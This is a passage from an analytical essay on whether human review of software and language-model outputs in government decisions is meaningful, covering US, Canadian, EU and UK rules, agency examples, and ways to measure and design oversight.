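The VA maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law. It agreed to revise the checklist and plans to improve the letters. It also argues that automated claims don't need an identical checklist, because software following fixed rules doesn't vary as people do. That is reasonable, but a mistake in a fixed rule will recur until somebody corrects it. Staff handle the claims that the software can't grant, so it doesn't refuse anybody on its own.

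Offices would need many more people to check claims as fast as software processes them. In Nieberg (2026), *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, Scott Hope of the charity Disabled American Veterans compares software that handles 2,000 claims a day with people who can handle 100. He supports automation but expects the people overseeing it to become complacent. Spending 21 minutes on each of 2,000 claims would take 700 hours a day, or about 117 officials working six hours each.

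Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in October 2026 because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges, strong risk management and continuous monitoring. These conditions concern computer networks, so he may not have been thinking of decisions about farm payments.

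Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, saying that "you are still responsible for the consequences". Speakers from the National Institutes of Health and the Library of Congress stressed governance without directly taking a side. Rojas's position is at least more candid than having officials sign decisions they have no time to read. But while a staff shortage explains why an agency doesn't review its decisions, it doesn't make them safe to leave unreviewed.

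### Losing practice at the task

Officials learn what a normal file looks like by working through many files. Someone who has decided several hundred back-injury claims may notice when a file lacks an assessment of how long the claimant can sit. An official who mostly reads summaries gets less of that practice, and a new official may never get it.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people given direct answers by an AI system came to rely on it more over time. When it later gave incorrect guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. This is evidence of reduced vigilance rather than lost skill, but either would lead reviewers to make fewer corrections.

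Staff turnover can make the loss of skill hard to reverse. If 30% of an office's officials leave each year, only about a third of those who decided claims before the model was introduced will remain after three years (0.7³ = 34%). The office may then have few people who can do the work when the model fails, or teach others to recognise its mistakes. Losing practice at formatting letters is harmless, but an official who can't decide a claim without the model can't properly review the model's decision.

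### Reasons for disagreeing, but not for agreeing

The Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend next steps in immigration cases. Training materials mention various recommendations, including ones about deportations and bail conditions. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

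IPIC doesn't appear to be a language model. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that the tool applies business rules and "is not trained". It also said staff are free to accept or reject the tool's recommendations and have no targets for either. An official with a heavy caseload would still have a reason to accept, because rejecting takes longer. Privacy International complained to the regulator about these "design nudges" in August 2025, according to Computer Weekly. The rules create this incentive, but measuring its effect would mean comparing officials' choices with and without the requirement.

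Requiring officials to explain rejections can help developers fix the tool, and it discourages officials from overriding a correct recommendation because of a hunch or a prejudice. But the requirement mainly increases how much doubt officials need before they object, and it doesn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, 4% of them wrong, and an official catches 80% of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions. As in the previous section, the final decisions contain 176 errors. If a burdensome form makes the official require one more standard deviation of doubt before objecting, the catch rate falls to about 44%. The official then makes almost no wrong changes, but total errors rise to about 229. If the form raised the threshold by only half as much, the total would be about 169, slightly below the original 176. A short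 note may therefore have no effect on errors or even reduce them, while a long form that delays the next case can increase them considerably.

### What override figures can show

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, which ran from 2014 to 2019, is an example from before language models. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, describe it as a tool for measuring employability and allocating help. A program placed people in one of three profiles based on answers chosen from fixed lists. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

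*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people couldn't appeal against the profile, and that the roughly one third classified as lacking "employment potential" were excluded from most employment programmes. When a category is difficult to change, clerks may leave it alone even if they disagree with it, so a low override rate may reflect the procedure more than their judgment.

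A large number of overrides can be misleading too. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) reports that staff overrode warnings in the software for rating disability claims 50,800 times between April and September 2024. The warnings come from fixed rules, and staff may override them when they don't fit the evidence or current policy, but an official in a hurry can also dismiss a correct warning. Calculating an override rate would also require the total number of warnings.

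An override rate becomes more informative when an office also knows the model's error rate:

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ model's error rate

If officials change 1% of outputs and the model is wrong 4% of the time, they have caught at most a quarter of the errors. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, they could have caught them all. Accepting 99% of outputs could therefore be careless or correct, depending on how often the model is wrong.

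### The moral crumple zone

When a decision turns out to be wrong, the easiest person to find is the one who signed it. Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the signer similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Suppose the official with 20 minutes per claim signs the refusal of the warehouse worker's benefit without reaching the page that says the worker can't sit for long. An investigator can truthfully say the page was in the file and the official didn't read it. The office may then discipline the official and order more training, but keep the same model and target. This is unfair to the official, who controlled neither, and the next official will probably make the same mistake.

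The term doesn't excuse everyone who signs. The Philadelphia employee could have opened the documents, and other reviewers took more than four times as long. The employee had enough control to deserve some of the blame, and so did the managers who allowed the approvals to continue. How much blame a person deserves depends on what they could realistically have done differently.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility is lost through choices about how to design the technology and the institution around it, and that using AI doesn't make this loss inevitable. They also describe a traditional bargain in which officials give up some discretion in exchange for little or no personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. A reviewer in a moral crumple zone gives up that discretion but is still exposed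 to blame.

### Signing other people's work

Defenders of quick approval can reply that senior officials have always signed work they didn't do. A minister can't reread every file, and a government whose officials all repeated each other's work would decide very little. Before the grants were cancelled, for example, chairs of the humanities endowment accepted its advisory council's recommendations "more than 90 percent of the time" because they trusted peer review, according to testimony cited by McMahon.

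The reply shows that a high acceptance rate is not suspicious in itself. But outside experts, the agency's staff and the council had already considered each proposal by the time it reached the chair. Congress also normally required the chair to get the council's advice before deciding on an application. The chair's signature was therefore only one of several checks by people who could object.

Several checks are better than one only if they don't all miss the same things. If three stages each independently stop half of the weak proposals, one in eight reaches the chair (0.5³), compared with four in eight if all three miss the same half. A summary, recommendation and draft from the same model are closer to the second case, as the warehouse worker's claim showed. An official who accepts 90% of those drafts is therefore relying on much less prior checking than the chair, who accepted the same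 share.

A high approval rate is justified when there is good evidence that the earlier work is usually right and the signer can still recognise and stop the exceptions. For a model, that evidence would have to come from the office's own kinds of cases, including unusual ones, and from checks against the original files. Long use isn't enough, because the software for survivors' benefits had been used for years and its decisions still had the defect that the analyst reported in 2020.

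Schmitz and Bryson stress that accountability works partly because people respond to penalties. Penalties can't deter a model, so the people who select, test and maintain it have to answer for its performance. Schmitz and Bryson also want officials who use AI to be able to verify that it is working correctly. Production targets have to allow time for this.

A supplier can replace a model overnight for every case, and an official who then keeps approving 90% of the drafts is relying on the record of a system the office no longer uses. By contrast, peer reviewers usually join and leave one at a time, so a chair's experience of the process remains a fairly good guide.

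## When the law counts a human as having decided

An official who approves nine drafts out of ten may be using judgment or only clicking a button. Agencies, auditors and courts sometimes have to find out which, because several legal rules depend on whether a person made the decision.

Suppose a national housing agency can pay for 100 home repairs and receives 300 applications. A language model scores each application against the agency's criteria, ranks them and drafts refusals for the lowest 200. An official approves the 200 refusals in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. The official has the authority to reject any draft but opens none of the applications, and nobody else at the agency has read them.

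The official signed the refusals. An American agency would have to determine whether the model's ranking was a "principal basis" for them and, if so, add safeguards. A Canadian agency would only need to know that the model had helped. If no human was meaningfully involved, the refusals may be unlawful in the European Union, and the applicants would gain extra rights in the United Kingdom.

### The American "principal basis" test

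*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules for AI use at most federal agencies. Russell Vought issued the memorandum, usually called M-25-21, as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It defines an AI use as high-impact if the output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, jobs, credit or critical government services.

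Vought doesn't define "principal", but he writes "a principal basis", so a decision can presumably have more than one. A score could then count as a principal basis even if the official also had reasons of his own. Brookings describes the rule as using "the principal basis", which would let an agency avoid the safeguards by pointing to any factor that mattered more than the score.

Agencies can read the memo strictly or leniently. Vought writes that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so adding a reviewer isn't enough to avoid the label. But he adds in a footnote that AI can be part of the process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, if its output doesn't "actually" serve as a principal basis for a decision.

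Vought also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding requests for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers. The list is a little circular, because its introduction covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is what an agency is trying to determine. An agency that thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer and normally publish a summary.

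For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before using it, if necessary by sending questions to a supplier's product and checking the answers.
- Write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
- Monitor the system for harmful effects and for changes in how well it works.
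- Train the people who use it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public comment on the system.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies had to stop using any other high-impact system that didn't comply by 3 April 2026.

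These safeguards give a refused applicant limited protection. Vought notes that the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so an applicant can't have a refusal overturned just because the agency chose the wrong label. The label also doesn't stop an official from approving 200 refusals in an hour, though someone would have to justify that as suitable oversight.

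### Approving without reading

The most detailed official interpretation of the test concerns hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), Scott Kupor, director of the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), urges agencies to use more AI in recruitment. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, according to GovExec's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM's chief information officer thought "overly cautious" agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

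Kupor calls the right inquiry "functional, not formal". An agency should identify what actually justifies the decision in its documented way of working. If the model's output does, it is a principal basis even when a human formally approves the result. If the official reaches an independent conclusion from the record, the output has merely informed the decision. Kupor considers four kinds of use generally not high-impact:

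- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions, which officials then check and adopt
- helping to evaluate applicants, for instance by screening or summarising résumés, if the official decides from the underlying documents
- checking a hiring file for missing papers before the final offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

The conditions matter most in evaluating applicants. The official has to review the whole application, not only the model's summary, and justify the result from the application itself. The use becomes high-impact if officials "ratify AI outputs without independent review of the underlying record", or if an official's reason for rejecting someone only restates the model's reason without checking it.

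Under Kupor's further conditions for scores and rankings, each score must trace back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, so that an official can review how it was reached and confirm that the plan produces that score. If nobody can trace the score, it is likely to be a principal basis "whether or not a human official certifies the result".

If the housing agency were hiring staff instead of repairing homes, its 200 refusals would almost certainly be high-impact on this reading, because nobody had reviewed the applications. Kupor lets officials review a score's derivation "in summary form", but they would still have to review the full application because Kupor's conditions apply together. An official might read "roof 20 out of 40, income 10 out of 30, health 5 out of 30" in 18 seconds and confirm that it adds up to 35, but this wouldn't reveal that the model had missed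 a letter about a child's asthma.

The agency's procedure could also be better on paper than in practice. The agency itself classifies the use, and its written explanation might state that an official independently reviews every application. Kupor's model wording commits the agency to revisit the classification if testing or an audit shows that the review isn't working. A record of 18-second approvals would be good evidence of that, but somebody would have to check the record.

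Even an official who meets the conditions may not be very independent. Kupor doesn't require the official to read the application before seeing the model's assessment. Participants in the résumé experiment could read every résumé and still followed moderately biased recommendations. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the guidance is generally a positive step, but he finds its treatment of applicant evaluation the most striking problem. He argues that a summary or recommendation can greatly affect who gets a job without the agency having to apply the safeguards.

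Kupor's memo covers only hiring, and he describes its conclusions as OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB. The housing agency could adopt the same reasoning but doesn't have to.

### How departments have applied the test

The Department of Homeland Security, which handles border control and immigration enforcement, has often concluded that tools presumed to be high-impact are not. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department reasoned that the technology only supported decisions.

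One of them is Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE), a tool that Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A language model extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records, and officers use these leads to plan enforcement operations. In its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS argues that the tool outputs only address data, that officers validate the data before acting and that enforcement decisions depend on a full investigation.

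The argument is reasonable if officers compare each address with the warrant, which should take less than a minute, but much weaker if they usually go straight to the address on the screen. Under Kupor's functional approach, the agency would have to know which they do, but the entry has no information on how often officers check an address or find a mistake.

Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, rejects the department's general reasoning. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), she argues that a model has already selected and framed information by the time an official sees it. The official can't unsee the output, so it partly shapes what he does next, even if he believes his judgment is independent.

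Taken alone, that argument is too broad. It would make almost any output that an official reads a principal basis, even a spelling suggestion, since that also influences its reader. Froude's main example is more persuasive. DHS uses surveillance towers that detect people, vehicles and animals near the border and alert agents to possible people. The department says the towers aren't high-impact because they only report that something is there. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

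Both sides can be right about the towers because they are describing different decisions. The alert is plainly a principal basis for sending agents to a place, but it may not be one for arresting somebody there, since the agents can look at the person and ask questions. Vought's definition covers "decisions or actions", which would include sending the agents, but the agency still has to decide whether a visit by armed officers has a significant effect by itself. The housing agency could similarly argue that the ranking just organises the official's queue and that only the signature is a decision.

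Reclassifying a use can also leave the public with less information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a tool for identifying travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its list of safeguards. DHS did explain why it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, which it described as an advanced search function. It also reclassified one airport security tool as high-impact. ICE relabelled a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in use since September 2025.

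Departments have also classified similar tools differently. In January ICE listed its résumé-scoring tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, as high-impact, and it had retired the tool by July. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plans to have generative AI do the "first cut at scoring" of essays for nursing scholarships. HHS hadn't marked this use as high-impact or presumed high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* HHS hasn't started using the tool and could still change the label, but both tools score applicants competing for a limited number of places.

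The table uses counts from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds OMB's 2025 data.

| Department or agency | AI uses listed | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Agriculture | 162 | 4 | 2% |
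| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 reporting agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this spread. The veterans department runs hospitals and uses AI to help read medical tests, while most of NASA's entries are research projects. The low count at HHS is harder to explain, because the department deals with health, refugees and separated children. It classed two uses as high-impact, down from four in the equivalent categories a year earlier.

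Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 85% of those with the earlier risk labels were now labeled high-impact. Another 32 lost their risk label, and for more than half of these the agency said the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Most agencies therefore haven't used the new test to remove labels from their risky systems wholesale. According to Just Security, DHS also cited human review as a reason to avoid the safeguards for several tools under the previous administration's rules.

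The high-impact label doesn't guarantee the safeguards either. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies had left the answer blank for 317, but a blank doesn't show that no process exists, and some systems weren't yet in use. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the veterans department later completed the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

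Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the test itself is flawed. She told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is "part of the decision-making process".

### Canada's rules for software that assists

Canada draws the line roughly where Friedler suggests. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive covers federal systems that make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment.

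A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the results. The answers put the system at one of four levels, from minor and easily reversible effects at level I to very serious and irreversible ones at level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human has to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Departments also have to check the system's data for unintended bias before launch and explain to clients how and why they reached a decision.

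The directive would cover the housing agency's model because the model scores the applicants, regardless of the official's 18 seconds. That time would matter only if the system reached level III, and its level isn't obvious. A family refused this year can apply again next year, which suggests a modest and reversible effect, but a winter in a damp home could permanently harm a child with asthma.

At level III, a human must make the final decision, but the directive doesn't specify how much of an application that person has to read. This is the difficulty that the broad definition avoided. A lenient department could accept the official's click as a decision, while a strict one would consider it a nominal sign-off.

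Because the directive covers every system that assists a decision, a department may have to assess a modest tool that sorts letters as well as one that recommends refusals. Staff who fill in many questionnaires may start to treat them as a formality. The directive's levels reduce this problem by setting lighter requirements for low-risk systems. The directive applies only to federal institutions, so it would not cover a Canadian city running the same grants.

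### When a score is itself the decision

European law can forbid a fully automated decision as well as require safeguards for it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable protections.

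A public body usually needs a law that authorises the automation. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. A housing agency that looks for "households in greatest need" would struggle to meet the second requirement.

The agency would therefore want to show that its decisions weren't solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The housing official has the authority and perhaps the competence, but considered only the drafts. A regulator who followed the guidelines would very probably treat the 200 refusals as solely automated.

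The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave the lender a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

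The Court of Justice was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. An agency that buys rankings from an outside company could create the same gap. It is less clear that the reasoning applies when one agency both runs the model and signs the refusals, because the applicant can demand an explanation from that agency.

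It is also unclear how heavily an official must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The housing official followed the ranking 200 times out of 200 without reading anything, which seems to be enough. But suppose the official had read every application and still agreed 195 times. On a strict reading, the score would still be the decision because it almost always determines the outcome, while on a more lenient one, the official drew on the applications and happened to agree with an accurate model. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle this, and a court would probably want to know what happened in the five disagreements.

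In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of situations in which they are allowed. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the change. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so the housing agency would face the same argument about its official.

### The EU's AI Act and preparatory tasks

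The EU's AI Act regulates an AI system and the way an office uses it, whether or not a human makes the final decision. It lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance, so means-tested repair grants probably count, though an agency could argue that a particular grant isn't essential.

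Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
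- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files

This exemption resembles the American distinction between informing and justifying a decision. ELITE's address extraction looks much like the Act's example of a narrow procedural task, so European law wouldn't necessarily be stricter about that step alone. A summary of an asylum interview is harder to classify because the software prepares material for the official but can also influence the result by leaving something out.

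The exemption doesn't cover the housing agency's ranking system. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as health or finances. Ranking households by need is profiling, so the system is high-risk however careful the official is.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret and override its output. Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and tell people that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

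Article 26 doesn't set a minimum time per case. An inspector could argue that an official with 18 seconds lacks the necessary support, or that nobody can interpret an output without seeing what the model read. The agency could reply that it trained the official and never set a quota. The Article 26 duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

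### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new articles that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

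British organisations have more freedom than before to let software decide. They may fully automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. To automate these fully, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

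The housing agency's legal position could therefore depend on a doctor's letter. If the model took a child's asthma into account, the refusal of that family's application used health data, and the agency would probably need legal authority to automate it. The agency could automate the refusal of an applicant who wrote only about a broken boiler, as long as it provided the safeguards. An agency that approves all 200 in one batch may not know which of them used health data.

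Parliament didn't define "meaningful" any further. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its guidance on AI and data protection under the earlier law that reviewers should play an active part, weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available data and have the authority to go against it. The housing official fails most of these conditions. A harder case is an official who spends four minutes on each application, which is enough to read the form but not the attached letters. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful, so the standard could change without a new Act.

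A British agency has less reason than a German one to pretend that an official reviews its decisions. If no sensitive data is involved, it can admit that its refusals are automated and keep issuing them, but it must offer each applicant human intervention. An official who carefully reads 30 applications from people who object may find more mistakes than one who clicks through 200. But this depends on people objecting, and the applicants in greatest difficulty may be the least likely to do so.

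### Whether model-written reasons are enough

All four legal systems also impose duties to give reasons, which can apply even if the official was properly involved. American agencies must generally tell people briefly why they have refused a written request. EU institutions have to give reasons for their decisions, and national authorities often have a similar duty when they apply EU law. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and the courts often do so as a matter of fairness. In Canada, the Supreme Court ruled in *Vavilov* (2019) that the reasons for a decision must justify it in light of the facts and the law.

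An official can meet all of these duties without having typed the text, as long as it gives the grounds on which the official acted. English courts are reluctant to let a public body replace its original reasons with better ones after somebody challenges the decision.

It is hard to say whose reasons the housing agency's letters contain. Suppose a letter says that an application had "no estimate for the roof". The official passed on that conclusion without having reached it. If the applicant did attach an estimate, she can still use the letter to prove the mistake on appeal.

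The sentence about the estimate may also fail to explain the score, since a model's stated reason isn't always the real one. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. An agency could explain the points if its model only extracts facts for a fixed points system, but if the model assigns the score directly, the agency may have nothing reliable to offer except the prompt and the output. The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision.

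Judges don't always ask whether a person or software did the work. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, software that organises information from applications. The Federal Court accepted that an officer had made the decision. It held that it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of any part AI had played. A judge who took this approach to the housing case could uphold a correct refusal even if nobody had read it, because the ruling would depend on whether the refusal was reasonable and not on how long an official had studied it.

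American courts have an older rule that fits the case more closely. In 1936 the Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that limited fees at the Kansas City stockyards. It ruled that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence, although competent subordinates may sift and analyse it first. The rule concerned decisions that require a full hearing, which a repair grant may not. It is also an open question whether a language model can count as a competent subordinate.

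The rule is also difficult to enforce. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Supreme Court said that lawyers shouldn't have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record. Courts normally presume that officials did their work properly unless strong evidence shows otherwise, as the emails and testimony did in the humanities grants case. A log of 200 approvals in an hour might also be strong evidence, and lawyers could get it without questioning the official about his thoughts.

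A court could also misread the log. If three caseworkers had spent two weeks reading the 300 applications and recording their own conclusions, the official could properly sign 200 refusals in an hour, and the timestamps would look the same. The caseworkers' notes would show the difference, provided they wrote them before seeing the ranking.

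## Designing and measuring review that can change a decision

A log showing 200 approvals in an hour can reveal that officials barely reviewed the cases, but only after the refusals have been sent. An office could test beforehand whether its officials would catch the model's mistakes, but governments have seldom required this. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. None required agencies to test in advance how well people and the algorithm work together.

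### Green's argument and the main reply

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks these policies can do harm. His evidence comes mostly from studies of risk scores and predates the spread of language models in government. In those studies, people often followed wrong scores, overrode right ones and gave more weight to whatever the score measured. Lawmakers who assume that a reviewer will stop mistakes may therefore allow tools they would otherwise reject, and the agency can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

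One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green concludes that the court gave judges an instruction they couldn't follow.

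Green would require agencies to show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that the decision suits one, that the algorithm is reliable and that people can oversee it. The evidence on oversight would come from experiments, first with members of the public, because those are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval. Green would ban some uses however good the review is. At the humanities endowment, for example, a perfect check of ChatGPT's labels wouldn't have made the purpose of the cancellations lawful.

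The main reply is that keeping a useful tool from officials also harms applicants. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which irrelevant numbers, the wording of a question and a person's group influenced judges who worked without software. Benefits officials may have similar weaknesses. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make government more capable and easier to oversee, because courts and the public could use it to examine records too large to read themselves. Green doesn't want agencies to reject all algorithms, so the dispute is mostly about what should happen while the evidence is missing.

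Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year. Its officials get 8% wrong on their own, and it hopes that a model will halve this. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 550 test files decided with the model and another 550 without it. At up to an hour and a half per file, the test would take ten officials about five and a half weeks. If the model works as hoped, the delay leads to about 40 errors that the model would have prevented, and 1,100 other claims have to wait. If the model instead raises the error rate to 12%, skipping the test leads to 400 extra errors every year, and perhaps nobody notices. The test seems worth the wait for a tool that recommends refusals, though probably not for one that sorts the post.

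### Deciding before seeing the output

Seeing a recommendation first can pull an official's judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring. An official who reaches a view before seeing the recommendation avoids this. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings using image-recognition software, not a language model. Eleven saw the software's results immediately, while eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could then revise it.

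| | Saw the output immediately | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that a flagged finding was present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

Deciding before seeing the software's advice seems to have protected people from some bad advice but also made them ignore some good advice. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, although the software was more accurate than they were. The accuracy figures cover findings on which radiologists usually agree. If they held elsewhere, deciding first would reduce total errors only when the software was wrong more than a third of the time. With so few participants, both differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but an office with a good model can expect to lose some accuracy if its staff decide first.

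Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which designs that interrupt automatic acceptance reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, but also an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which such designs made automation bias worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checking can also make people more attached to a wrong first view.

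The radiologists needed about three minutes per image, but a benefits official would have to read 80 pages before forming a view. The model would then save almost no reading time, although saving that time is often the reason for buying it. But the official would know what is in the file and could notice a sentence that the summary left out.

### Making mistakes easier to find and report

Links to pages in the file address a different failure, in which the model makes a claim that the file doesn't support. If the output reads "can sit for an hour (page 43)", an official can check the claim in seconds. *AI Watchdog* found across five studies with 731 participants that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Links take little effort once someone has set them up, and ordinary software can confirm that a quoted phrase is on the page.

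Pointing reviewers to the right passage may not be enough for them to catch an AI's mistake. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public used AI suggestions to judge teaching sessions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 76%. Wrong suggestions led to more errors in every format, including one that highlighted passages. Officials also can't use a link to find a sentence that the model omitted.

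Some forms make disagreement harder than agreement, as the Home Office's immigration tool did by requiring officials to give reasons only when they rejected its recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Requiring a reason for agreement too would make the effort more equal, though the experiment didn't test that remedy. If each reason took two minutes, an office with 120 cases a day would spend four hours a day writing them. Officials may also start pasting "the evidence supports this" into every case. A more specific question, such as which page most favours the opposite outcome, is harder to answer without opening the file.

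### Slower work and random checks

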